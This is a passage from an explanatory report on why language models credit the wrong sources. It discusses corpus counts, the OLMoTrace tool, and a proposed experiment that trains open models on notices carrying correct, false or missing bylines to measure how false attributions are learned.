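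Later training clearly affects how models treat sources. Khan and colleagues compared two models that other developers had built from the same version of Llama by different methods, and found that their preferences differed markedly. They also searched ten training corpora for outlets' names near the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts didn't match the models' rankings. Fox News had high counts but ranked low, while the BBC and CNN had lower counts and ranked high. The measure was crude because it ignored whether the text praised or criticised the outlet, but the result suggests that you can't predict which sources a model will favour by counting names in a corpus.

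The copies that the Tow Center found affected answers through live search. The article in the DMS Retail case was laundered in the ordinary sense of the word, but it was a newspaper feature about whales, not an official statement. The case doesn't show whether the same page was ever in a training corpus.

### Tracing an answer to its training text

GPT-5.1 named the wrong author for thousands of quotations. As a first check, a researcher could search a large open corpus for each quotation and see whether the wrong name appears beside it. The model may have learned a false attribution if the name often appears there, and was probably guessing if it hardly ever does. The quotations that Berman and colleagues discarded for having several authors would be especially useful.

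The check would be more convincing with a model whose training data is public. OLMoTrace, a tool the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its own OLMo models, finds long passages in a model's answer that occur word for word in the training data and shows the user the documents that contain them.

Suppose an OLMo model repeats the agency's sentence and credits the fictitious doctor. OLMoTrace might show that the training data contains version B but not version A. A researcher could then look for the doctor's name in the training copy of version B and, if extraction software had removed the byline, use the web address to find the original page. If the training copy never contained the name, version B's byline couldn't have caused the error, though another page might have.

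A match suggests where an error came from but doesn't prove it. The model might have learned the advice from a reworded copy such as version C, which an exact search would miss. It might also have learned the sentence from one document and the doctor's name from another. When the data contains 50 identical copies, the tool can't identify which ones influenced the model. To find out whether a byline caused an error, researchers have to change the byline and retrain the model.

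### An experiment with bylines

The experiment would need three versions of one small corpus. Researchers could write 1,000 notices from invented agencies, without naming the agency in the body of any notice. The first version would have the right agency's name at the top of each notice, the second an invented doctor's name, and the third no name. Everything else would be identical, including the order of the documents. The researchers would then train a copy of the same open model on each version and repeat the process several times to average out chance differences.

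All three versions should also include short profiles of the agencies and doctors. Otherwise, only the second model would be trained on text containing the doctors' names, and it would name them more often for that reason alone.

The researchers would then ask each model who issued the advice in every notice. If d is the doctor whose name was on a notice in the second version, the effect of the false byline is:

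$$E = P_{\text{false}}(d) - P_{\text{missing}}(d)$$

The effect of the false byline is the rate at which the model trained with false bylines names the doctor, minus the rate for the model trained with no bylines. Subtracting the second rate allows for guessing. If the rates are 40 percent and 5 percent, the false byline accounts for 35 percentage points.

A model will almost certainly learn to connect a name with text that always follows it. A test with mixed bylines would be more informative. If 90 copies of a notice name the agency and ten name the doctor, a model might credit the doctor 10 percent of the time, or it might almost always credit the agency. In the second case, occasional false bylines would do little damage as long as accurate copies survived deduplication.

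A few variations would separate the rival explanations:

- To test rarity and weak recall, the researchers would vary the number of copies from one to 1,000. If recall is the problem, even the model with correct bylines will fail on rare notices and improve on common ones.
- To test the effect of later training, they would question each model before and after giving all three the same training as chatbots. If a model stops naming agencies that it could name before, the bylines are not to blame.
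- To test search, they would first keep it off, then let the models search a small artificial web that contains both originals and copies.
- To test authority, they would ask which of two conflicting notices is right, and whether clinics must follow the advice or may ignore it.

The experiment would be affordable, because it could use a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the size Krasheninnikov and colleagues used in their study of random tags. It wouldn't show how many of a commercial chatbot's errors come from false bylines, since that also depends on how common false bylines are in the chatbot's corpus.

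The comparison between correct and missing bylines might matter most in practice, because extraction software often removes bylines and many documents in real corpora lack them. If the model trained without bylines does much worse at identifying the issuer, corpus builders could reduce the problem by keeping the bylines already on the pages, though this would also keep the false ones.
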